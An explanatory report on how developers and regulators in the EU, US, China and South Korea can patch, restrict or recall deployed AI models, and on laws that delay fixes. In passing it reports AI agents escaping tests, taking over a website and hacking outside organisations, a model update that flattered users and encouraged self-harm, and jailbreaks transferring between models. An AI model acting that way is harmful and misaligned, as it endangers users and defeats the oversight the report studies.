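# Recalling or patching a deployed AI model across legal jurisdictions

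## What it means to recall or patch an AI model

Recalling or patching an AI model means correcting it after people have begun to use it. Tests before release miss some faults, so a developer may learn months later that its model gives real help with a weapon, or drops its safeguards when a user words a request cleverly. The developer then has to change, limit or withdraw the model. How far it can do so depends mostly on who holds the copies. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI withdrew the update after outside evaluators found the fault. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's files for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the model's downloads at over three million a month and treats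 its release as irreversible.

### The parts of a deployed model

The core of a deployed AI model is its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weight file and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers normally add other parts. The system prompt is a set of written instructions that precedes every conversation. Safeguard classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Serving software sends each request to a machine, runs the calculation and picks the words of the reply.

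*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes made after release into three layers: the weights, the system around them (instructions, classifiers, routing, access to tools) and the surface, where for instance a chatbot may switch to another model in mid-conversation. A stricter classifier or a new instruction leaves the weights as they were, so anyone who gets past the block can still use the dangerous ability. Retraining alters the weights and is harder to undo. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), engineers can detach an add-on module, but they must restore a complete earlier copy of the model to reverse a change spread through its inner layers.

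Sometimes the fault lies outside the model's weights. In August 2025, users of Claude, the model family of the US developer Anthropic, began to complain of poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs in the serving software. One sent short requests to servers set up for very long ones, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. Another inserted stray Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Engineers corrected the routing and reversed the other recent changes without changing the model.

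The steps open to a developer have names that everyday speech tends to blur:

| Step | What it does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Removes or blocks a fault while the model stays in use | Weights, instructions, classifiers or serving software |
| Rollback | Returns users to an earlier version | Whichever parts differ between the two versions |
| Restriction | Narrows who may use the model, how much, or for what | Access rules and filters |
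| Withdrawal | Stops further supply | Distribution; copies already out keep running |
| Recall | Takes back or disables copies in users' hands | The copies themselves |
| Retirement | Ends access on a planned date, usually after notice | Access; the developer may keep the weights |

Withdrawal and recall are nearly the same for a hosted model, one that runs on servers its developer or a cloud partner controls, because the customer never had a copy and loses access when the servers stop running it. Deleting a downloadable model from a website withdraws it, but copies people have already downloaded still work. Statutes draw the line between withdrawal and recall in their own terms. Retirement is the routine case. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Requests to the model then fail, though the company has committed to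 preserving the weights. Sixty days suits a customer who must rewrite software but would be too long to wait if the model had a dangerous fault.

### Four channels of deployment

A developer has the most control over copies of a model on servers it operates. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what it can do there: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It can also see failures, within limits. Anthropic's engineers were slow to diagnose the 2025 bugs partly because the company's privacy controls restrict when they may read users' conversations. Outsiders see much less. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers that sell access to their models and found that none lets an outside party verify that the model answering a request is the one in the published safety tests. The Chinese developer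 DeepSeek kept one model name for nineteen months while changing the model behind it in ten documented releases. Regulators therefore have to rely mostly on the developer's statement that a hosted model has been patched.

When a cloud company hosts a developer's model, the developer may be unable to find or fix a fault itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, rents out other firms' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model and AWS copies the software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see the logs or customers' prompts. AWS therefore has to install any fix and is better placed to notice a failure, if anyone is. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days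 and reviews them itself, without sharing them with Anthropic.

Handing a fix over to cloud partners takes time. Anthropic deployed its routing fix on 4 September 2025 and had finished the rollout on its own platforms and Google's cloud by 16 September, but the rollout on Bedrock was still in progress. Partners also set their own retirement dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own platforms on 20 April 2026, while AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 13 November as the model's end date in three Asian regions, nearly seven months later. Whether a copy counts as the developer's or a partner's depends on who operates the servers, not on the cloud's brand. Anthropic itself operates the Claude service on Microsoft's Foundry and one of the two on Google Cloud, so those copies count as the developer's own.

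In an on-premise deployment, the model runs on the customer's machines. Google sells two versions, and the difference matters in a recall. In the first, described in Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*, Gemini models run in the customer's building on hardware that stays connected to Google, so updates can still reach them. The second is air-gapped, meaning it has no outside connection. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells customers to download the software elsewhere and carry it in on a portable drive. A developer can publish a fix for such a site, but someone there has to fetch and install it. Until then, nobody outside can tell whether the model is failing or whether the fix has arrived.

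The developer of an open-weight model gives up control of it by design. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that attackers could retrain the released models to bypass safety refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Each holder decides whether to install a corrected version. Holders can also train the model further, compress its weights or merge them with another model's, then pass on the derivative without the developer's knowledge. Nobody has a complete view of the copies in circulation. File-sharing sites can still take a model down, and a cloud company that rents out chips could shut off a copy running on them if it knew what the customer was running.

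Legal rules affect all four channels. A server's location affects which authorities can reach it, and a user's apparent location decides whether geoblocking (refusing service to a country) applies. Export controls, which require a licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or persons, can depend on a person's nationality, wherever that person is. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a US order to cut off foreign nationals led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Data localization laws, which keep certain data inside a country, can prevent engineers elsewhere from getting the logs they need to find a fault. So two customers in the same channel may get a fix on different days, or one may lose the model altogether.

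### The first framework for corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave the first systematic treatment of what a developer should do when a released model proves dangerous. They worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, and borrowed their structure from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. Their range of corrections runs from mild to drastic:

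- limits on users, from blocking one account to an "allowlist" that leaves access only to vetted customers;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- limits on capabilities, such as filtering outputs, shortening the text a model can take in at once, or retraining it to drop a dangerous skill;
- limits on uses, such as banning high-stakes applications or cutting the model off from the web;
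- shutdown, which covers removal from the market, cutting power to the servers, destroying the model, and a ban on re-release until independent reviewers approve.

Developers can combine these measures. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company finds that agents built on its model are running a destabilization campaign, and it brings back an hourly cap on prompts for everyone except customers such as emergency services. The paper recommends having such intermediate options because a shutdown breaks whatever customers have built on the model, and a company that fears that damage will hesitate to act. It cites two early chatbots, Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica, which their makers pulled after 16 hours and three days respectively, when hardly anything depended on them. According to the paper, companies will probably become more reluctant to shut down a model as customers depend on it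 more, for example after hospitals and utilities have used it for a year.

The framework divides the process into four stages. During preparation, the developer models threats, sets the thresholds that trigger a correction, decides who may order one, and arranges fallbacks with customers whose safety depends on the service. Monitoring covers repeated testing, watching inputs and outputs, and sorting real alarms from false ones. Execution begins with containment, which may be as simple as disabling an account, and then moves to remediation, which is slower and involves fixing the cause and checking that the fix hasn't broken anything else. Recovery includes deciding whether to restore the model at all, and the framework sets a very high bar for restoring a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe.

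All of this requires access to the model. *Deployment corrections* chiefly recommends that developers keep control over that access and require any partner holding the weights to carry out their corrections. It excludes open-weight models because restrictions on them would be "largely unenforceable." For the models it does cover, its framework is a sound guide to the options, and later proposals take up the same concern. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes that Chinese developers commit to emergency measures in advance. But *Deployment corrections* bases its argument on hypothetical cases, which don't measure how quickly a correction spreads or how many copies it misses.

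### Coverage, and why it differs from safety

A simple quantity makes that question precise. Coverage is the share of a model's use that a patch or recall has reached by a given time. If channel *i* carries a share *s*ᵢ of all use, and the correction has reached a fraction *c*ᵢ(*t*) of that use by time *t*, then

coverage(*t*) = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ(*t*)

where the sum runs over the four channels and the shares add up to 1. The figures below are invented. They suppose an open-weight model whose developer also sells hosted access, since a model with closed weights would normally leave the last row empty.

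| Channel | Share of use | Corrected after 30 days | Contribution to coverage | Use still uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Cloud partner | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.010 |
| On-premise | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Open-weight | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.135 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.78 | 0.22 |

Coverage after a month is 0.78. On-premise and open-weight copies account for 0.21 of the missing 0.22, although they carry less than a third of the use. Reaching the last cloud customers would add 0.01, while raising the corrected share of on-premise sites from half to nine-tenths would add 0.06. In practice, the lower rows also have the worst inputs, because download counts don't measure how many copies are running or how heavily people use them.

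For a fault that affects users at random, such as garbled output or bad medical advice, harm should fall roughly in line with coverage, provided the fix works. Misuse may fall less, because someone who wants a dangerous answer can switch to an uncorrected copy. Suppose misuse was spread across the channels in the same way as ordinary use, and half of the misusers reached by the fix move to uncorrected copies. Coverage is still 0.78, but the fix prevents only 0.39 of the misuse. If they all move, it prevents none.

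How many would move is an empirical question, and surely depends on the effort involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that removing a model from the main hosting sites significantly hinders many casual malicious users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) expects the danger from the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because of the resources needed to run and retrain them. These assessments offer some reassurance about amateurs but very little about states or competent criminal groups.

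Uncorrected copies can also weaken the corrected ones. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which users of a leaked model develop attacks on another company's hosted model faster than that company can patch it, until the company has to withdraw the model. Attacks have transferred between models in practice. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards) that researchers discovered on Meta's downloadable Llama 2 and that also worked on the hosted models GPT-4 and Claude.

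Coverage can also understate how much danger a developer has removed. If one account is responsible for most of the abuse, closing it barely changes coverage but removes most of the danger, at least until the person behind it finds another copy of the model.

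## Which authorities can order a model withdrawn

If a developer knows about a fault and does nothing, a recall or patch depends on whether an authority can compel it to act. The European Union's AI Act explicitly provides for the withdrawal and recall of AI models. The United States has no federal statute that does so, but in June 2026 its government used export controls to much the same effect. Chinese regulators can suspend an AI service, and South Korea's science minister can order a company to stop breaking the country's AI law.

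### How the EU defines recall and withdrawal

The AI Act separates an AI system, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, from the general-purpose AI model inside it. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into their products. The Act defines recall and withdrawal only for systems. *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act defines recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers have it. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system "in the supply chain being made available on the market." The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 package of amendments, changed neither definition, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

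Both definitions describe an aim, so a provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market) that tries to disable every copy and fails has arguably still carried out a recall. The recall definition also requires a deployer, and the Act excludes from that term anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The definition therefore doesn't seem to cover a hobbyist running a downloaded system at home.

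It's less clear what the words mean for a bare model, a file of weights with no product around it. For general-purpose models, "making available on the market" means supplying them for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free, so a demand to restrict that supply has a clear meaning. "Withdraw" and "recall" are defined only for systems, and the natural reading is to apply those definitions to models too. The provider of a hosted model could then satisfy either demand by refusing requests from the EU. For an open-weight model, deleting the files would count as withdrawal, but a recall would require the provider to disable copies it can't reach. Perhaps a notice asking holders to delete their copies would count as a measure "aiming" at recall, but nobody has tested that in court.

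The definitions also don't settle what happens to products that other companies have built on a recalled model. This gap matters less for a product like ChatGPT, whose maker also makes the model. The definitions apply directly to such systems, and according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Omnibus as it stood in May gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of them.

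### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself, through the AI Office. Four articles of the Act give it progressively stronger powers.

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can begin by requesting a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for the reply.

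The AI Office can also test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the documents are insufficient or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. These powers could partly fill the gap in outside verification that Abraham and Bucknall found. A regulator could use its access to check that a patch works, but would still have to establish that customers are getting the same version.

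The power to seek a withdrawal comes in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate," the Commission may request a provider to do any of the following:

- comply with its duties under the Act;
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

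The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request mitigation on the second ground. Oddly, the article sets no such requirement for withdrawal, the most drastic measure, so read literally it would let the Commission request one without testing the model. I would be surprised if it tried that in an ordinary case, because EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, and a provider could argue that a patch would have been enough.

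Although the Commission only "requests" measures, Article 101 lets it fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry them out. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The threat of a fine should persuade most companies to comply, but nothing in the four articles lets the Commission shut down a server, seize weights or give orders to a cloud company that hosts someone else's model. A model can therefore keep running after its provider has been fined.

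A negotiated patch seems more likely than a recall. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, in which companies offer remedies to end an investigation without a formal finding against them. A developer facing withdrawal could offer a stricter safeguard classifier. The dialogue is optional, so it needn't delay an emergency measure. Article 94 also applies a rule from EU product law that gives companies at least ten working days to respond before a measure is taken, except in urgent cases.

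### Open-weight models, foreign providers and high-risk systems

The Act applies even to developers who give their models away, because its definition of a provider covers supply "for payment or free of charge." Articles 53 and 54 exempt open-source providers from most paperwork and from appointing an EU representative, unless their model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The exemptions don't limit Article 93, so the Commission can request the recall of a large open-weight model even though its developer can't fully comply.

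It is even harder to order the withdrawal of a derivative model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines normally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most people who retrain a downloaded model use far less, so the Commission can't address an Article 93 request to them as providers.

The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint an authorised representative there to answer requests and keep the documentation. The Commission therefore has a contact in Europe, but the people who can change or stop the model may all be in California or Hangzhou. A company with few European assets or customers also has less to lose by ignoring a fine.

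The Act has stronger withdrawal rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform distributors and deployers. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a breach can set a deadline of at most 15 working days for correction, withdrawal or recall. If the company misses the deadline, the authority can ban the system from its national market or have it recalled. The authority can also act against importers, distributors and deployers, whereas Article 93 covers only providers.

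These rules will have little effect for some time. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028. Those duties include Article 20. Article 79 is an enforcement procedure in a different chapter, so authorities can already use it against practices the Act bans, but not to enforce high-risk requirements that don't yet apply. The powers over general-purpose models kept their original date.

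### The EU's enforcement record

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for cases where those are not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information."

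Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. One set asked makers of advanced models how they prevent theft of the model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Another asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some leading developers received no request because they were already in close contact with the Commission. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, which the company must answer or risk a fine.

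The Commission's tone sharpened in September, after several incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of tests. On 7 September The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating thousands of OpenAI agents that had allegedly taken control of a German website in May. Four days later the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models," according to an AFP report quoted by Cornelißen. Regnier's wording is stronger than the Act's. Under Article 93, the Commission makes a request and the provider carries out the recall.

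The European Commission has not asked OpenAI or Anthropic to withdraw a model, and it has announced no such request to any other provider. In October its AI Office sent both companies requests for information about agents that had hacked outside organisations during tests. The office had judged the documents they supplied voluntarily to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the Commission. By 6 December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies, a spokesperson said in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal proceedings might open in December or January.

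These would be awkward cases for a first withdrawal. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told Euronews that the exemption covers the incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's broader view that the duty to control systemic risk runs from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no consensus on how the powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act regulates products and depends on concepts such as "placing on the market." Even if the Commission is right about the duties, a model that nobody can buy or download cannot be withdrawn from the market, so a fine or a binding commitment on testing would fit better.

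Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin raises a different problem in the same article. A provider can respond to a restriction by announcing that it has shut the model down and is using another one. If the new model has the same fault, or the company's testing is as lax as before, the withdrawal achieves very little. Pandit suggests that regulators consider measures such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

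Staffing limits how many models the AI Office can examine. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen had told parliament the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that would enforce the rules at 36 people. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He also notes that when the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months but issued no fines in the first year. Four months without a withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the Commission will never order one.

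### Export control in the United States

US law gives the government a quicker tool, though Congress designed it for a different purpose. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. Commerce normally does this through published rules, but it can also impose the requirement on particular transactions by writing privately to a single company. This is called an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce may use these letters for activities that it finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, and has regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

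A further rule extends this power to people inside the United States. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on US soil, the release counts under the regulations as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export." An engineer from India working in Texas can need a licence to see a file that an American colleague can open without one. Permanent residents and people with asylum are exempt.

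The June 2026 order to Anthropic apparently combined these powers. The government has not published the order, so *Just Security* could only infer its legal basis from reports that the commerce secretary had issued it. The article calls the legal tool familiar but the order's breadth unprecedented, because it covered foreign nationals everywhere, including in the United States. By its terms, the order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic disabled them for everyone.

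Export control is attractive to a government with no recall statute because it is fast. Commerce can send a letter without public consultation, a scientific finding or a court's permission. The 2018 statute also exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge a federal agency in court. By comparison, the EU procedure gives a provider several chances to object or offer a fix.

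Export controls have serious gaps as a safety law because they concern where technology goes and who receives it. They offer no obvious way to deal with a model that gives Americans bad medical advice or encourages self-harm, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update did. Their application to hosted models is also doubtful. A chatbot user receives answers while the weights stay on the server, and Commerce's earlier guidance on cloud computing treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export. A company willing to fight the government might therefore have a decent argument that ordinary access is not an export.

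US export regulations generally don't apply to software and technology that anyone can obtain freely, so publishing a model's weights usually takes the model outside them. The Commerce Department would therefore have the least power over open-weight models, whose copies can't be recalled, and the most over closed models, which their developers can already switch off.

*Just Security* points out that secrecy around the June order also keeps other developers from knowing what threat it addressed, what would remove that threat, or whether their own models have similar weaknesses, so they can't learn from the order which faults to fix. The article suggests that Commerce may have little besides private, one-off directives unless the government accepts broader AI safety rules.

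Anthropic has proposed a narrower power. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. A court hearing would protect developers from arbitrary orders and put the government's evidence before a judge. But the standard seems too high for most faults a developer would want to patch. It might even exclude a model that gives real help with a weapon, if the government could not show that anyone was about to use it.

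Private parties can also ask a court to act. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings of danger. That law allows a judge to forbid an unlawful practice, but private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of it. The suit targets future development, so a win would not necessarily remove any model now in use.

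### China and South Korea

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as retraining the model, and report to the authorities. A 2023 draft gave providers three months to complete the retraining, but the final text requires prompt action without setting a fixed period.

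In China, if a provider breaks the Measures and no other law sets the penalty, regulators can issue a warning and order a correction by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. For a service offered from abroad, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, must notify "relevant bodies" to take technical measures, which in practice can mean blocking it. So China doesn't depend on a foreign developer's cooperation as the EU does, at least for hosted models.

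These powers cover a wider range of faults than US export control, since illegal content in China includes political speech as well as dangerous instructions. They are less suited to model files, because the Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, exempt research and development that does not reach that public, and set no procedure for recalling downloaded weights. A regulator could suspend a Chinese company's chatbot while copies of the same model kept running on private machines in China and elsewhere.

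South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation after an investigation. Withdrawing a model could presumably be one way to comply, but the act has no recall procedure like the one in Article 79 of the EU's AI Act. The Korean act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market, and it requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. The fine is small for a large developer, so its reason to comply would have to be a wish to stay on good terms with the government.

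### Who receives the order

| Authority | What it can order or request | Who must act | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Article 93 | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | The model's provider | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| EU national authorities, Article 79 | Correction, withdrawal or recall of an AI system | Providers, importers, distributors, deployers | A risk and a breach of the Act |
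| US Commerce Department | A licence before export or release to foreign persons | The company that receives the letter | Weapons or other national security concerns |
| Chinese regulators | Correction, then suspension of a service | The service's provider | A breach of the Measures |
| South Korea's science minister | An end to a violation | The AI company | A violation found by investigation |

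Each authority can give orders only to the people listed in the third column. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, one order can stop it for every customer in the country, provided the developer can tell which customers are there. If someone else holds a copy, the authority also needs legal power over that holder, whether it is a cloud company, an on-premise customer or someone who downloaded the weights.

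The texts also set no test for whether a recall has worked. None of them requires the developer to report what share of copies has stopped running, although the Commission could ask for that figure under Article 91. A developer could answer from its own records if it hosts the model, but could give little more than a download count if users have downloaded it.

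## Laws that stop or delay a fix at a border

The law can stop or delay a fix even when the developer is willing to make it. Some rules keep the developer from seeing the logs that would reveal the fault. Others prohibit the developer from sending a finished fix. A third group requires the operator to get approval before switching the fix on. Legislators wrote most of these rules to protect privacy or national security, without model patches in mind, so it is often unclear how they apply to a patch.

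### Diagnosis: logs that have to stay in the country

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires operators of critical infrastructure, and other companies that handle large amounts of personal data, to store in China the personal data they collect there. Rules from March 2024 let a company outside critical infrastructure send ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year abroad without any procedure. If the data cover more people than that, the company needs a standard contract or a certificate. If they cover more than a million people, or more than 10,000 when the data are sensitive, the Cyberspace Administration of China must first carry out a security assessment. It has 45 working days to do this and can extend the deadline.

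Chatbot users discuss their health and finances, and Chinese law treats such information as sensitive. A foreign developer that wanted full logs from a popular Chinese service would therefore probably need the assessment, and nine weeks is far too long to wait for evidence of a dangerous fault. Developers can avoid the assessment by anonymising the data, because the law doesn't cover data that no longer identify anyone. A few anonymous prompts are usually enough to reproduce a jailbreak. Anonymising works less well for a fault like GPT-4o's encouragement of self-harm, because an engineer may have to read a long, personal conversation to see what went wrong.

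India has a stricter rule for payment companies. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India has required them to store their full transaction data only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but must then delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier. If a model that screens Indian payments for fraud began to fail, engineers in California could keep a copy of the records for a day at most, and would then have to examine the records on servers in India.

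The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, lets personal data leave the EU under certain safeguards. EU regulators count remote viewing from outside the EU as a transfer, so an engineer in Texas needs a legal basis to open a German customer's logs. US companies can get this basis by certifying under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The rule shouldn't delay a fix if the developer has prepared for it.

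Local operators create a further barrier. The Chinese company 21Vianet, for example, operates Microsoft's cloud in China, so it is the first to hold incident records there. A 2021 Chinese regulation forbids people who find an undisclosed security flaw in a network product from telling foreign organisations, except the product's provider. An operator could therefore tell a foreign developer about a flaw in the developer's software. Whether a jailbreak counts as a security flaw under the regulation, and a model as a network product, is untested.

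### Delivery: the ban on Kaspersky's updates

In 2024 the US government banned Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus programs, from sending security updates to software that people had already installed. In its *Final Determination* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls for the Commerce Department, found that Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the security service FSB, and that antivirus software has access to everything on a machine. Russia could use the software to steal data, plant malicious code through an update, or hold updates back from chosen customers. Kaspersky offered safeguards, but the bureau rejected them, partly because none dealt with the risk that it would deliberately withhold updates.

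The Commerce Department signed the ban on 14 June 2024 and prohibited new sales from 20 July. From 29 September, Kaspersky could no longer send updates in the United States or run its Kaspersky Security Network there, through which users' machines report suspicious files. The order therefore made it harder to diagnose problems as well as stopping the company from sending fixes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's public explanation, *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. Prohibition*, describes the delay as time for users to find another product. According to a bureau press release, anyone who kept the old software faced no penalty but took on the security risk.

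Few users had to make that choice. On 19 September, many users found that an overnight update had replaced Kaspersky with UltraAV, a product of the US company Pango Group. *Kaspersky’s US Exit Sparks Outrage as UltraAV Takes Over Systems Without Consent*, published by SecurityWeek, puts the US customer base at roughly one million. Kaspersky had emailed its customers, but many missed the message. Some complained that UltraAV came back after they removed it. Pango said it didn't want to leave anyone unprotected after the deadline.

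The United States could use the same powers, which cover technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, against a Chinese developer's model. An order like the 2024 Kaspersky ban would leave installed copies running with whatever faults they had when updates stopped. It would also prohibit American companies from reselling the model or building it into their products, but private users could keep using it. They would have less reason to switch than users of an antivirus program, which soon becomes useless without updates. The model would work as well as before, but jailbreaks discovered later would remain unpatched.

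The UltraAV switch also suggests that a developer with advance notice can use its last permitted update to replace or disable the product. For a model, that would work only on machines that still accept the developer's updates, so it would not reach air-gapped sites or downloaded weights.

### Delivery: the licences for Huawei phones

The US government treated Huawei, the Chinese phone and network company, differently at first. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 affiliates on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can't receive US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. Google supplied the Android software on Huawei's phones, so the listing threatened updates to them. Four days later a 90-day exemption, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019), took effect. It let American companies send updates and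 patches for phone models on public sale by 16 May. It also covered existing networks, work on 5G standards and disclosure of security flaws to Huawei.

Commerce extended the licence several times and tightened its wording in August 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's revised *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed bug fixes and security patches as long as they did not "enhance the functional capacities" of the original software or equipment. It also clarified that the licence requirement applied to items, so a service that transferred no controlled item didn't need a licence.

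The Federal Register's *Temporary General License* (2020) extended the licence for the last time, to 13 August 2020. Before deciding what to do next, Commerce asked for comments and received 25. All thirteen companies and trade associations supported the licence, and one commenter warned that millions of unpatched Huawei devices would leave "an enormous gap in security." The other twelve comments, from individuals or anonymous writers, were highly critical of Huawei, the licence or Commerce itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) let the permission for device updates lapse and kept only the one for security research and disclosure. An American company could still tell Huawei about a flaw, but it needed a licence to send controlled software that would fix it, and Commerce's policy was to presume denial.

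It is unclear how many phones lost updates as a result. Google had promised to support existing devices "as long as it is permitted," according to Computer Weekly's *Google warns users not to mess with Huawei devices*. When the licence expired, Google said the licence had allowed the updates, while Huawei said the expiry would have "no impact" on existing phones, according to Android Authority's *Huawei's US license has expired* (2020). Fortune (2019) explained that Google's security updates should still reach Huawei through the public, open-source Android project, but more slowly.

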